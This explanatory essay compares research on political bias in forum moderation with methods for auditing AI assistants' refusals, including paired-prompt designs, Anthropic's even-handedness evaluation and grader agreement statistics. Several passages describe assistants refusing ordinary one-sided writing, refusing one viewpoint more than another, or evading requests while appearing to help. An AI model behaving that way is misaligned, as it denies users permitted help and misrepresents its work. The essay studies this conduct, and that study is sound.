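*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study by researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit and the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, measured how often offenders faced consequences for attacks in comments. At least ten crowd workers labeled each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and applied it to 63 million comments. They then checked what happened in the seven days after each apparent attack in 2015.

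A warning or a block followed 11.3 percent of the comments that the classifier marked as attacks. Only 63 percent of the marked comments were attacks by the crowd workers' standard, so the researchers divided 11.3 by 0.63 and estimated that 17.9 percent of real attacks led to a warning or a block. This assumes that no false alarm led to a warning or a block, so the true figure may be lower. The study counted only action against the writer. Editors often delete attacks quickly, so an attack that brought no penalty may still have been deleted.

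Almost 80 percent of the attacks came from more than 9,000 users who each made fewer than five that year. Another 34 users made more than 20 each and were responsible for almost 9 percent. Banning the worst offenders would help, but most attacks would continue. Users who had made more attacks were more likely to be warned or blocked.

Attacks also came in clusters. Of the comments immediately before and after an attack, 15.6 percent were also attacks, compared with 0.7 percent around other comments. One insult may provoke another, or a heated subject may produce both. Either way, moderators have reason to watch whole threads as well as individual comments, as Hacker News does.

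Wikipedia's editors have struggled to agree on a standard for punishing rudeness, and the incivility blocks proposal, which was meant to make blocks more consistent, failed to win consensus. Because so many attacks go unpunished, administrators could favour one side by overlooking its insults, even if every punishment they gave was fair. Researchers could detect this only by comparing how administrators treat similar behaviour by people with different views.

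### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant can cut insults from a user's draft, as the Hacker News guidelines recommend. Like Wikipedia, it can also have separate rules for different kinds of writing, requiring balance in an overview of rent control but not in a post arguing against it.

The limits on political topics apply less well to AI assistants, because they depend on the site's purpose. In 2021 dang defended them by saying that Hacker News "is not a general-purpose discussion site", and compared them to not letting people walk dogs in a library. The maker of a cooking assistant could make the same argument, but the maker of a general assistant can't, because its users reasonably expect help with politics.

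Forum members also return, so moderators can warn someone, watch for improvement and review months of comments before deciding on a ban. An assistant often has only one conversation to go on, which doesn't show whether the user argues about rent control once a year or every day. That history isn't needed, because writing a one-sided post is an ordinary task. An assistant that refused it as "ideological battle" would be refusing to argue for any view.

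Both sites leave a public record that users can learn from, though Hacker News's is incomplete. Wikipedia publishes its arbitration decisions. Hacker News moderators post many of their warnings publicly, but they don't explain every penalty. When DeVault asked them to publish a log, they replied that explaining everything would be hopeless because there was too much of it, but that they answer questions by email. Fisher could see from the front page that his post had fallen, and the moderators explained why when he wrote to them. When an assistant refuses a request in private, nobody else sees the decision, and the user has no list of past refusals to compare it with.

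Hacker News users can appeal the killing of a post by vouching for it or emailing a moderator, who may reverse the decision. When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user can reword it or try again, and may get a different answer. But that doesn't correct the rule for the next user, whereas a moderator's reversal might.

An assistant has some advantages over a moderator. It can easily give a reason for every refusal, although the reason may be wrong, as the reasons GPT-4.1 gave about length often were. It can also apply its rule to every request, whereas Wikipedia's administrators act against only a minority of attackers. But if the rule is biased, the assistant will apply the bias just as widely.

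According to the Hacker News FAQ, moderators intervene less when a story concerns Y Combinator or a start-up it has funded, because users' trust matters more than any one story. An AI company could also adopt a similar safeguard against self-interest by telling its assistant to be especially slow to refuse harsh criticism of the company.

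## Do moderators punish unpopular views when behaviour is the same?

Hoffman and Mehra's Wikipedia data couldn't show whether arbitrators treated both sides alike. Other researchers have tried to compare people who behave the same way but hold different views. They have done this on a knitting site, YouTube and Reddit, and in experiments where volunteers act as moderators.

### A debate forum for knitters

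Ravelry is a social network for people who knit, crochet or weave. Its users also argue about politics in a group called Big Issues Debate, whose rules ban personal attacks and tell people to "behave civilly". Users flag posts they think break a rule, and moderators decide whether to act. They usually leave the post up and strike through the offending words, so researchers can still read them.

*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) studied a debate group in which conservatives, a minority, complained of bias. Most people whose posts the moderators had struck accepted that they had broken a rule, but they said others got away with the same behaviour. Their complaint was that moderators enforced a tone rule on only one side. The paper tested this complaint on 350,376 posts that 3,320 users had written over almost ten years.

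To identify users with unpopular views, the researchers counted the "agree" and "disagree" tags that readers had given each user's posts in each Ravelry thread. They classed someone as a minority-view user if "disagree" outnumbered "agree" in most of that person's threads. As a check, two people read 40 posts without using the tags, and they nearly always judged the popular posts liberal and the unpopular ones conservative.

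Measuring behaviour was harder, because a list of rude words would flag swearing, which the group allowed, and miss sarcasm such as "You would make a great politician". The researchers used a statistical model that groups sentences by what they do in a conversation, such as making a claim or telling a joke, whatever the subject. Three of the ten types it found were most strongly linked with moderation: expressing a personal perspective, exclamations such as "le sigh", and questioning or judging other people's views. A post's risk score was its highest score on any of the three.

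Shen and colleagues then estimated how the odds of moderation depended on the writer's viewpoint, the post's risk score and the writer's record over the previous 30 days. With the risk score and the record held equal, the odds were about 5.7 times as high for posts by minority-view users as for posts by majority-view users. Raising the risk score by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by only about 1.6.

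The researchers still called the bias small because Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the variation among all posts, was 0.13, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Odds 5.7 times as high can produce such a small d because moderation was rare. If moderators struck 5 in every 1,000 posts by majority-view users, multiplying the odds by 5.7 would mean they struck about 28 in every 1,000 by minority-view users and left more than 97 percent alone.

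That supports the researchers' view that users exaggerated the bias. But they also called its impact "negligible", which seems to understate it. A conservative who posted every day would have had posts removed several times as often as a liberal who behaved the same way.

The gap may have come from users' flagging rather than from the moderators. Moderators acted on posts that users had flagged, and a conservative post had more opponents ready to flag it. Even if moderators judged every flagged post fairly, they would have missed more of the majority's offences. The system would then have treated conservatives worse through no fault of the moderators.

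The measure of viewpoint is also imperfect. Readers may click "disagree" because a post is obnoxious, so some users classed as holding minority views may only have been unpleasant. The check on 40 posts suggests that the tags mostly reflected politics, but the sample was small.

### Comments on YouTube

In 2018 American conservatives, including President Trump, accused social media companies of censoring them. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, tested the accusation on 84,068 comments under 258 political videos. They collected the comments in January 2018, checked again in June, and counted any that had disappeared as moderated. Researchers who collect comments only once can't see which ones disappear. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), for example, covers 1.85 million comments, but only those still visible on the day of collection.

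Jiang and colleagues labelled a video left-leaning or right-leaning according to whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its publisher's website on Twitter. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared 79 percent more often than comments under left-leaning ones. But those comments also contained more swearing, which in this study included slurs. The right-leaning videos also had higher rates of dislikes, and fact-checkers had rated more of them false.

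To allow for these differences, the researchers gave each comment a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with its features would appear under a right-leaning video. The features included the types of words in the comment, the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether its channel was politically extreme, and whether the video was false. They then matched each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest scores, and compared how often comments in each group disappeared. They repeated the procedure for three other comparisons.

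| Comparison | Share removed before matching | Share removed after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning v right-leaning videos | 2.35% v 4.20% | 2.51% v 2.52% |
| Centrist v extreme channels | 2.14% v 3.65% | 2.36% v 3.57% |
| False v true videos | 3.42% v 1.92% | 3.32% v 1.17% |
| Before v after a fact-check | 2.73% v 4.20% | 2.87% v 3.54% |

The gap between left and right had disappeared. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.17 percentage points in one direction to 0.16 in the other.

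This is good evidence against the simple claim that YouTube punishes the right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the matching also controlled for falsehood and extremeness, which concern what a video says. Comments under extreme channels still disappeared about 50% more often than those under centrist ones. Jiang and colleagues consider extremeness a legitimate reason for more moderation, since extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. Someone with radical but peaceful views might see the gap as viewpoint bias.

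The study also labelled the politics of each video, not of each comment. A liberal who insulted conservatives under a conservative video would count on the right-leaning side, so the study can't show how YouTube treated conservative commenters. The researchers couldn't tell whether YouTube, the channel's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They simulated what would happen if commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and the result for left and right held.

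### When a neutral rule falls harder on one side

Unequal burden occurs when a site applies the same rule to everyone but penalises one side more because that side breaks the rule more often. For example, two forums on rent control might each have 1,000 posts from supporters and 1,000 from opponents, and remove only insulting posts.

| | Even-handed forum: supporters | Even-handed forum: opponents | Biased forum: supporters | Biased forum: opponents |
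|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting posts | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Posts removed | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of insulting posts removed | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Opponents lost twice as many posts as supporters in both the even-handed forum and the biased one. In the even-handed forum, this was because opponents wrote twice as many insults. In the biased forum, both sides were equally rude, but moderators let more of the supporters' insults pass. The two forums therefore can't be distinguished by the number of removals alone.

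In a later paper, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, set out two formal tests that separate these cases. A site passes the test of independence if

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right),

which means that a post is equally likely to disappear whichever side it comes from. It passes the test of separation if

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J),

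where J stands for every legitimate reason to remove a post. Posts that are equally rude, for example, must then face the same risk. Both imaginary forums fail independence, because they remove 4 percent of supporters' posts and 8 percent of opponents'. Only the biased forum fails separation. YouTube, in the researchers' data, failed independence and passed separation.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues made a similar argument about Twitter in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. As Reason reported, they found that Twitter was much more likely to suspend conservatives than liberals, but conservatives were also much more likely to share links to low-quality news sites. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*, the researchers concluded that the difference in sharing could explain the difference in suspensions. The suspensions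 therefore weren't evidence that the policy was either biased or fair, because a company could have a good reason to suspend more conservatives and still be too hard on them.

A neutral rule needn't always burden the right more, because its effect depends on what the rule is and where a site applies it. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared, so a rule against sharing toxic messages might have removed more of the liberals' posts.

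Moderation can also affect some topics more than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) found in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* that removing toxic tweets reduces discussion of subjects that people often discuss in a toxic way.

### Moderators with opinions

Volunteers moderate each Reddit community and may have strong views. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, estimated the politics of moderators and commenters from data on 1.2 million users whose comments moderators had removed. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that went against their own politics. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was "not limited to any one side".

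This pattern is harder to explain without bias than a gap between left and right across a whole platform. If conservatives were ruder than liberals, both liberal and conservative moderators would remove more conservative comments. But people may be ruder when they visit a community that disagrees with them, which would produce the same pattern without bias. Researchers would need to compare equally civil comments to rule this out.

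In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues asked pro-choice and pro-life Americans to help a fictitious online forum remove inappropriate comments. In the second of their three studies, 540 people each judged 28 comments about abortion written for the experiment. Half of the comments were pro-choice and half were pro-life, and half of those on each side were offensive.

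Participants removed 47 percent of the offensive comments and 6 percent of the inoffensive ones, so tone mattered a great deal. Viewpoint mattered too. Participants removed 32.4 percent of comments that opposed their own position and 20.6 percent of those that supported it, and pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased.

The bias was larger among people who saw the cause as part of who they were. Those with a strong attachment to it removed about 36 percent of opposing comments and 19 percent of supporting ones, compared with 29 and 21 percent among those with a weak attachment. People also removed courteous opposing comments more often than courteous supporting ones, but they removed so few inoffensive comments that most polite opposing ones stayed up.

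These volunteers had no training or detailed rules, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation moderators face than of how often trained moderators give in to it. It is still the clearest evidence here that viewpoint can affect a decision that is supposed to be about behaviour.

Partisan moderators may also disagree about how strict to be with everyone. Appel, Pan and Roberts showed people false headlines that favoured either their own party or the other. They found some evidence that Democrats wanted to leave up falsehoods that helped their side, and stronger evidence that Democrats and Republicans differ over whether a site should remove misinformation at all. A moderator who is equally strict with both parties isn't biased between them, but will remove more posts from the party that shares more falsehoods.

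### When the measure of bad behaviour is biased

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to decide which posts count as bad behaviour before they can compare how moderators treat people who behave the same but hold different views. If their measure of bad behaviour favours one side, it can hide the bias they are looking for.

Suppose that in the biased forum, 50 of the supporters' 100 insulting posts call landlords "parasites", and the researcher's list of insults leaves that word out. The researcher counts only 50 insulting posts by supporters. If the moderators also overlook "parasites", all 40 supporters' posts they removed are among those 50. The researcher calculates a removal rate of 80 percent for supporters, the same as for opponents, and wrongly concludes that the forum is even-handed.

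The Ravelry study had a version of this problem, because Shen and colleagues identified risky behaviour from what moderators had struck. If the moderators were especially hard on a style that conservatives favoured, the risk score would count that style as bad behaviour, and the estimate would understate the true bias. The estimate could also overstate the bias if conservatives were rude in ways that the three types of sentence didn't capture, because some of the apparent bias would then be a fair response to rudeness.

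The most doubtful control in the YouTube study is the dislike rate. Jiang and colleagues included it because disliked videos may attract more people who flag comments. But if liberals dislike a conservative video and then flag harmless comments under it, matching on dislikes hides their bias.

The researchers did test two of their other controls. Replacing their word list with an older, more general one made little difference. They also re-rated the videos as if the fact-checkers had been biased. A slight bias against conservatives wouldn't have changed the result, but with a severe one, the matching would have shown YouTube removing more comments under right-leaning videos. The finding was also inconsistent when they left out videos close to the political centre, sometimes suggesting a bias against the left and sometimes against the right.

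Another solution is to let the disadvantaged side define bad behaviour. MIT Sloan reports that in the Twitter research, conservatives still shared more low-quality news when politically balanced groups or ordinary Republicans judged the quality. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that labels a post as misleading only when users with differing views agree. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. These results make it hard to attribute the whole difference to left-wing fact-checkers.

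That remedy may be harder to apply to tone, because people disagree about what is rude as well as about what is true. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how people from different social groups judged whether a site should remove the same comments. The groups applied different standards, so a simulated site removed different comments depending on who judged them. A study of tone should therefore report whether its result holds when each side's judgements define rudeness.

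In their third study, which was about gun rights, Ashokkumar and colleagues added offensive phrases to inoffensive comments, which changed the tone but not the argument. This largely avoided the problem of guessing how rude a stranger's comment was, though they still had to choose phrases of similar strength for both sides.

### What would show viewpoint bias

Different findings justify different conclusions about a site's moderators:

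| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One side loses more posts | Unequal burden, bias or both |
| One side loses more posts, but equally rude posts face the same risk | Unequal burden only, if the measure of rudeness is fair |
| Among equally rude posts, one side loses more | Bias somewhere in the system, perhaps among the users who flag posts |
| The side that loses more changes with the moderator's politics | Bias by moderators, unless people behave worse among opponents |
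| Moderators treat two posts differently when only the viewpoint differs | Bias by moderators |

By this standard, the Ravelry study offers moderate evidence of bias in the system, and the YouTube and Twitter studies show that unequal burden could explain most or all of a large gap. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* likewise reports little empirical evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives. The evidence of bias is stronger for volunteer moderators than for platforms.

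Even a perfect comparison of removals would leave out posts that people decided not to write. Huang and colleagues found that Reddit users talked less about politics in a community after moderators there had removed their comments. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which people change what they post to avoid penalties. In that model, a neutral rule against toxicity polarises what they write. If people on one side expect unfair treatment and stay quiet, a site may remove both sides' posts at the same rate and still have fewer posts from that side.

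## How does a paired-prompt audit work?

A paired-prompt audit sends an assistant two requests that differ in one respect, usually the viewpoint, and compares the answers. Economists used the same idea earlier to test employers for discrimination. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more calls from employers. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain the gap.

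Assistants are easier to test than employers because an auditor can send thousands of requests, each in a new conversation, so the assistant never receives both halves of a pair together. But their responses are harder to compare. An employer either calls an applicant back or doesn't, while an assistant may write five paragraphs for one side and four for the other, and someone has to decide whether that is equal treatment.

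### Anthropic's evaluation

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic chose 150 topics in American politics and wrote requests from two opposing positions on each. The requests covered nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about which research supports a position, for a total of 1,350 pairs. In a pair about rent control, one request might be for an essay arguing that cities should adopt it, and the other for an essay arguing that they should reject it.

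Anthropic put the requests to six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the six, then graded all the answers. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical report on the method, explains how the grader produced three scores:

| Score | What the grader reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Both answers in a pair | Chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful" |
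| Opposing perspectives | One answer at a time | Rates hedging from 1 (a direct argument) to 5 (mostly hedging) |
| Refusals | One answer at a time | Rates the answer on a scale from full compliance to unhelpful non-compliance |

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Anthropic could measure the probability the grader gave each option. It counted a pair as even-handed if "similarly helpful" had a probability above 0.5, and an answer as a refusal if the ratings at the refusing end of the scale had a combined probability above 0.5.

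To judge helpfulness, the grader considered evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, and originality and craft in stories. A pair of answers would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. An answer with a warning or apology did not count as a refusal if the model still did the task.

The separate refusal score matters because a model can treat both sides equally by helping neither. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models discuss international conflicts, found that GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions of a scenario but refused only one version in 3.8 percent of pairs. Its good fairness score therefore partly reflected consistent refusal.

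Anthropic's refusal score averages the two sides, so readers can't tell from it whether a model refuses one side more often. A rate of 5 percent could mean that a model refuses 5 percent of requests from each side, or 10 percent from one side and none from the other. One-sided refusals would lower the even-handedness score, but so would pairs in which one essay was merely weaker.

### Results in November 2025 and later

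The November 2025 results apply only to these model versions and settings:

| Model | Company | System prompt | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4, with Sonnet 4.5 at 3 percent and Opus 4.1 at 5 percent.

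The comparison between companies is less reliable than the table suggests. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, and Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 may therefore have scored lower partly because of its settings, although Gemini came first without a system prompt. OpenAI had its own test, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the company had reported less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

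Newer Claude models have scored higher on Anthropic's test. In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests to write funny political stories and to convince the user of a position.

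In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that figure. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic adjusted its grading software in June 2026, which slightly changed the results for earlier models.

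Scores close to 100 percent make it hard to tell models apart. Anthropic also designed the test, trained the models and supplied the grader. It has published the prompts, so the training data for newer models may include them. The high scores are good evidence that recent Claude models treat opposing sides similarly on this kind of request, but weaker evidence about requests the test doesn't include.

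The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but a model may also present both sides to evade a user's request for only one. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports 75.8 percent on its consumer app, compared with 59.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

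### How reliable is the grader?

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models grade a sample of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's grades matched GPT-5's in 92 percent of cases and Opus 4.1's in 94 percent. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other in 85 percent of cases.

Agreement of 92 percent is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs passed. Suppose two graders each passed 90 percent of pairs at random. Both would pass 81 percent of the pairs and both would fail 1 percent, so they would agree 82 percent of the time by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

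kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two graders agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. If they agree 92 percent of the time and chance predicts 82 percent, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Anthropic reported a kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The two Claude models may have agreed more because they share training methods, and perhaps biases. Two graders with the same political slant could agree on every pair and both be wrong.

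According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two companies' graders disagreed most over Llama 4. When Anthropic investigated, it found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. An auditor who relied on GPT-5 would therefore have counted some evasions as equal treatment.

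The choice of grader can matter a lot. *Clash of Languages*, a later study by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), adapted Anthropic's procedure to test 11 models in 16 languages. Three graders from different companies marked the same pairs, and the share each one passed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent, a wider range than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results. The graders agreed on which topics had the most uneven answers and which side got the better ones, so these findings are more reliable than the overall percentage.

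An auditor can reduce the risk of a shared slant by asking people from both political sides to grade a sample. Reversing the order of the two answers would show whether a grader favours whichever it reads first.

### Why viewpoint pairs can't isolate tone

Anthropic's pairs cover many topics and tasks, but they don't vary hostility independently of viewpoint. A funny story, for example, could be gentle or cruel, but the test doesn't compare requests for the two versions. A test that used only civil pairs would miss an assistant that refuses hostile requests for one viewpoint but accepts them for the other.

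Users who run their own tests often change too much at once. Someone might ask for a respectful post about tenants and a mocking post about landlords, then conclude from a refusal of the second that the assistant protects landlords. The refusal might be due to the mockery, the target or both.

An auditor can separate these effects with a crossed design, which presents each viewpoint in each tone, like the four posts about rent control. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly gave invented applicants with white-sounding and Black-sounding names either stronger or weaker CVs. Stronger CVs helped the applicants with white-sounding names more. The researchers could see this only because they had varied names and qualifications independently.

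### A worked example

Let the refusal rate R(v, t) be the fraction of requests with viewpoint v and tone t that the assistant refuses. Suppose an audit compares view A, which supports rent control, with view B, which opposes it. The auditor writes 200 matched pairs in a civil tone and 200 in a hostile tone, for a total of 800 requests.

| | View A | View B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 3% (6 of 200) | 3% (6 of 200) | 0 points |
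| Hostile | 20% (40 of 200) | 35% (70 of 200) | 15 points |
| Hostile minus civil | 17 points | 32 points | 15 points |

The tone effect is the increase in refusals when the view stays the same and the tone becomes hostile:

tone effect for view v = R(v, hostile) − R(v, civil)

This is 17 points for view A and 32 points for view B. The viewpoint effect is the difference between the two views in the same tone:

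viewpoint effect in tone t = R(B, t) − R(A, t)

This is zero for civil posts and 15 points for hostile posts. The interaction measures how much the tone effect depends on the view:

interaction = [R(B, hostile) − R(B, civil)] − [R(A, hostile) − R(A, civil)]

= (35 − 3) − (20 − 3) = 15 points

The assistant in this example refuses hostile posts from either side more often than civil ones, but the increase is larger when the writer opposes rent control. An audit that used only civil posts would find a 3 percent refusal rate on both sides and miss the 15-point interaction. The average viewpoint effect across both tones, 7.5 points, would also be misleading, because it is too high for civil posts and too low for hostile ones.

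Adding a few hostile requests to a mostly civil audit wouldn't help much. If 5 percent of the requests were hostile, the overall refusal rates would be 3.85 percent for view A and 4.6 percent for view B. An auditor who looked only at these totals could easily dismiss the gap of 0.75 percentage points.

The result can also depend on whether the auditor compares differences or ratios. Suppose the refusal rates for civil prompts were 2 percent for A and 4 percent for B, and the rates for hostile prompts were 20 and 40 percent. Hostility would multiply both sides' refusal rates by ten, so a comparison of ratios would show no interaction. But the gap between the sides would grow from 2 to 20 percentage points. An auditor should publish all four rates so that readers can make either comparison.

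An auditor can add more factors in the same way. For example, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) recommends varying the identity of the person asking, because a model may adapt its answers to whoever it infers is asking.

### Could the gap be luck?

A statistical test can show whether luck is a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap among hostile posts. McNemar's test suits matched pairs because it uses only the pairs in which the assistant treated the two views differently. In the invented audit, the 200 hostile pairs divide as follows:

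| | View B refused | View B written |
|---|---|---|
| View A refused | 25 | 15 |
| View A written | 45 | 115 |

The assistant refused only view B in 45 pairs and only view A in 15. If viewpoint made no difference, those 60 pairs should split roughly 30–30. McNemar's statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of audits and reach 15 in about 1 in 10,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about 8 to 22 points. With a tenth as many pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would be 1.5, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

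This test covers only the hostile pairs, but the interaction depends on the civil pairs too. Even if the 12 civil refusals all fell in different pairs, the confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 7 to 23 points. That calculation assumes the civil and hostile pairs are independent. If the auditor wrote civil and hostile versions of the same 200 arguments, it would be better to calculate the interaction for each argument and average the results.

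### Are the two requests really opposites?

A statistical test can't correct for a badly matched pair of prompts. Amayuelas and colleagues asked for text "supporting", "defending" or "promoting" one side, and for text "opposing", "questioning" or "challenging" the other. A report that questions a policy may naturally be more cautious than one that promotes it. The models hedged more when arguing against something and refused those requests 2.86 times as often, although most of the refusals came from three of the 11 models. Some of that difference may be due to the wording.

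The positions in a pair may also differ in how much harm they threaten. Amayuelas and colleagues used a template that could generate paired requests for reports opposing and supporting gender equality. Gender, immigration and climate change were the three topics with the most uneven answers. A model that hesitated to oppose gender equality would be treating the viewpoints differently, but possibly because that position threatens people's rights. Its hesitation wouldn't show how it would treat opponents of rent control.

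An accurate assistant may also fail the test when most research supports one side. Anthropic's grader rewards arguments that cite reputable statistics and expert testimony, and the assistant will have more to cite for the better-supported side. Requiring equally strong evidence for both sides could reward a model that invents statistics for the weaker one. An auditor could avoid this by reporting disputes about values separately from disputes about facts.

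Hostile pairs also need insults of equal strength, so the auditor could ask both landlords and tenants to rate the insults, or add the same insult to both posts. The auditor can also use control pairs, as *Poli-Bias* does, and compare the differences in the main pairs with those in the controls. In a rent-control audit, the auditor could send the same request twice and see how often the grader judged the two answers unequal. That would show how much of the apparent bias was noise.

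The choice of pairs also affects the average. Anthropic's test weights its topics equally, so a model could do well on the average while treating a popular topic unevenly. The company acknowledges that a better test might weight topics by their importance to the public. The test may also not match people's actual requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a sample of 250,000 conversations in which users rarely asked Claude how to vote and more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue.

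### Refusals and evasions that an audit misses

Many audits of bias discard refusals before grading because there is little text to judge. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this practice with prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Discarding those refusals removed the disparity from the data.

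Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and gave them to seven automated graders, including word lists and language models, but none identified the disparity. Each grader scored one answer at a time, and a polite refusal contains little that looks biased. In the scores from the two language models that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones, including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer.

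A small programming mistake can have a similar effect. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their first search missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because the model had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The mistake made the model appear to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as those about Americans, when the correct figure was 1.76.

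The study concerned nationality, but its main recommendation also applies to political views. An auditor should report refusal rates for each group separately from the quality of the completed answers. Kashif and colleagues also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer and then do the task.

Evasions can also hide the interaction in the invented audit. Suppose 30 of the 70 refused posts against rent control were evasions. Counting them as answers would lower the refusal rate for hostile posts against rent control from 35 to 20 percent. That would match the rate for the other side, so the 15-point interaction would disappear.

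### Single requests and repeated runs

Anthropic's test uses single short requests, whereas real users often argue with a refusal or rephrase their request. Results can change in longer conversations. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the model declined all 300 prohibited requests in a single-request test of election misuse. It responded appropriately 91 percent of the time in conversations where simulated users gradually escalated their demands. That test measured safety rather than fairness, but a single-request audit would also miss an assistant that at first refused both sides' insults and then gave way to only one side.

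Results also vary between runs. If Anthropic's 1,350 pairs were independent, a score of 95 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But nine pairs share each topic, and a model biased on one pair may be biased on the others. If all nine always passed or failed together, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The true margin is probably between these figures, so the ranking of the top four models in November 2025 could easily have been different.

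Wording may matter more than this randomness. Besides testing even-handedness, Amayuelas and colleagues measured whether each model's neutral text was closer to its arguments for or against a position. About 88 percent of the variation occurred among requests that shared a model, language and topic. This variation hardly changed when the researchers set the models to answer as predictably as possible, so most of it came from the wording of the requests. An audit should therefore include several versions of each request.

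Repeating a request still helps check a suspicious result. When The Stochastic Parrot tested GPT-6 Luna, the model declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 tries, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. That is stronger evidence than a single refusal, but ten tries at one pair don't count as ten pairs, because any quirk in the wording affects all ten tries.

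## Do assistants refuse some views, or some users, more than others?

An assistant could be biased against certain views or certain users. It might refuse to argue against rent control for anyone, or it might answer tenants more readily than landlords who ask the same question. Auditors test for bias against views by changing the request and revealing nothing about the user, and for bias against users by keeping the question the same and changing what they tell the assistant about the person asking.

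### Requests for contentious speech

SpeechMap, a volunteer research project, asks models to write contentious speech and publishes the results. Another model grades each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. By the time of its update on xAI's Grok 4.20, SpeechMap had graded 569,000 answers from 269 models. About 64 percent were complete, 28 percent denials and 7 percent evasive.

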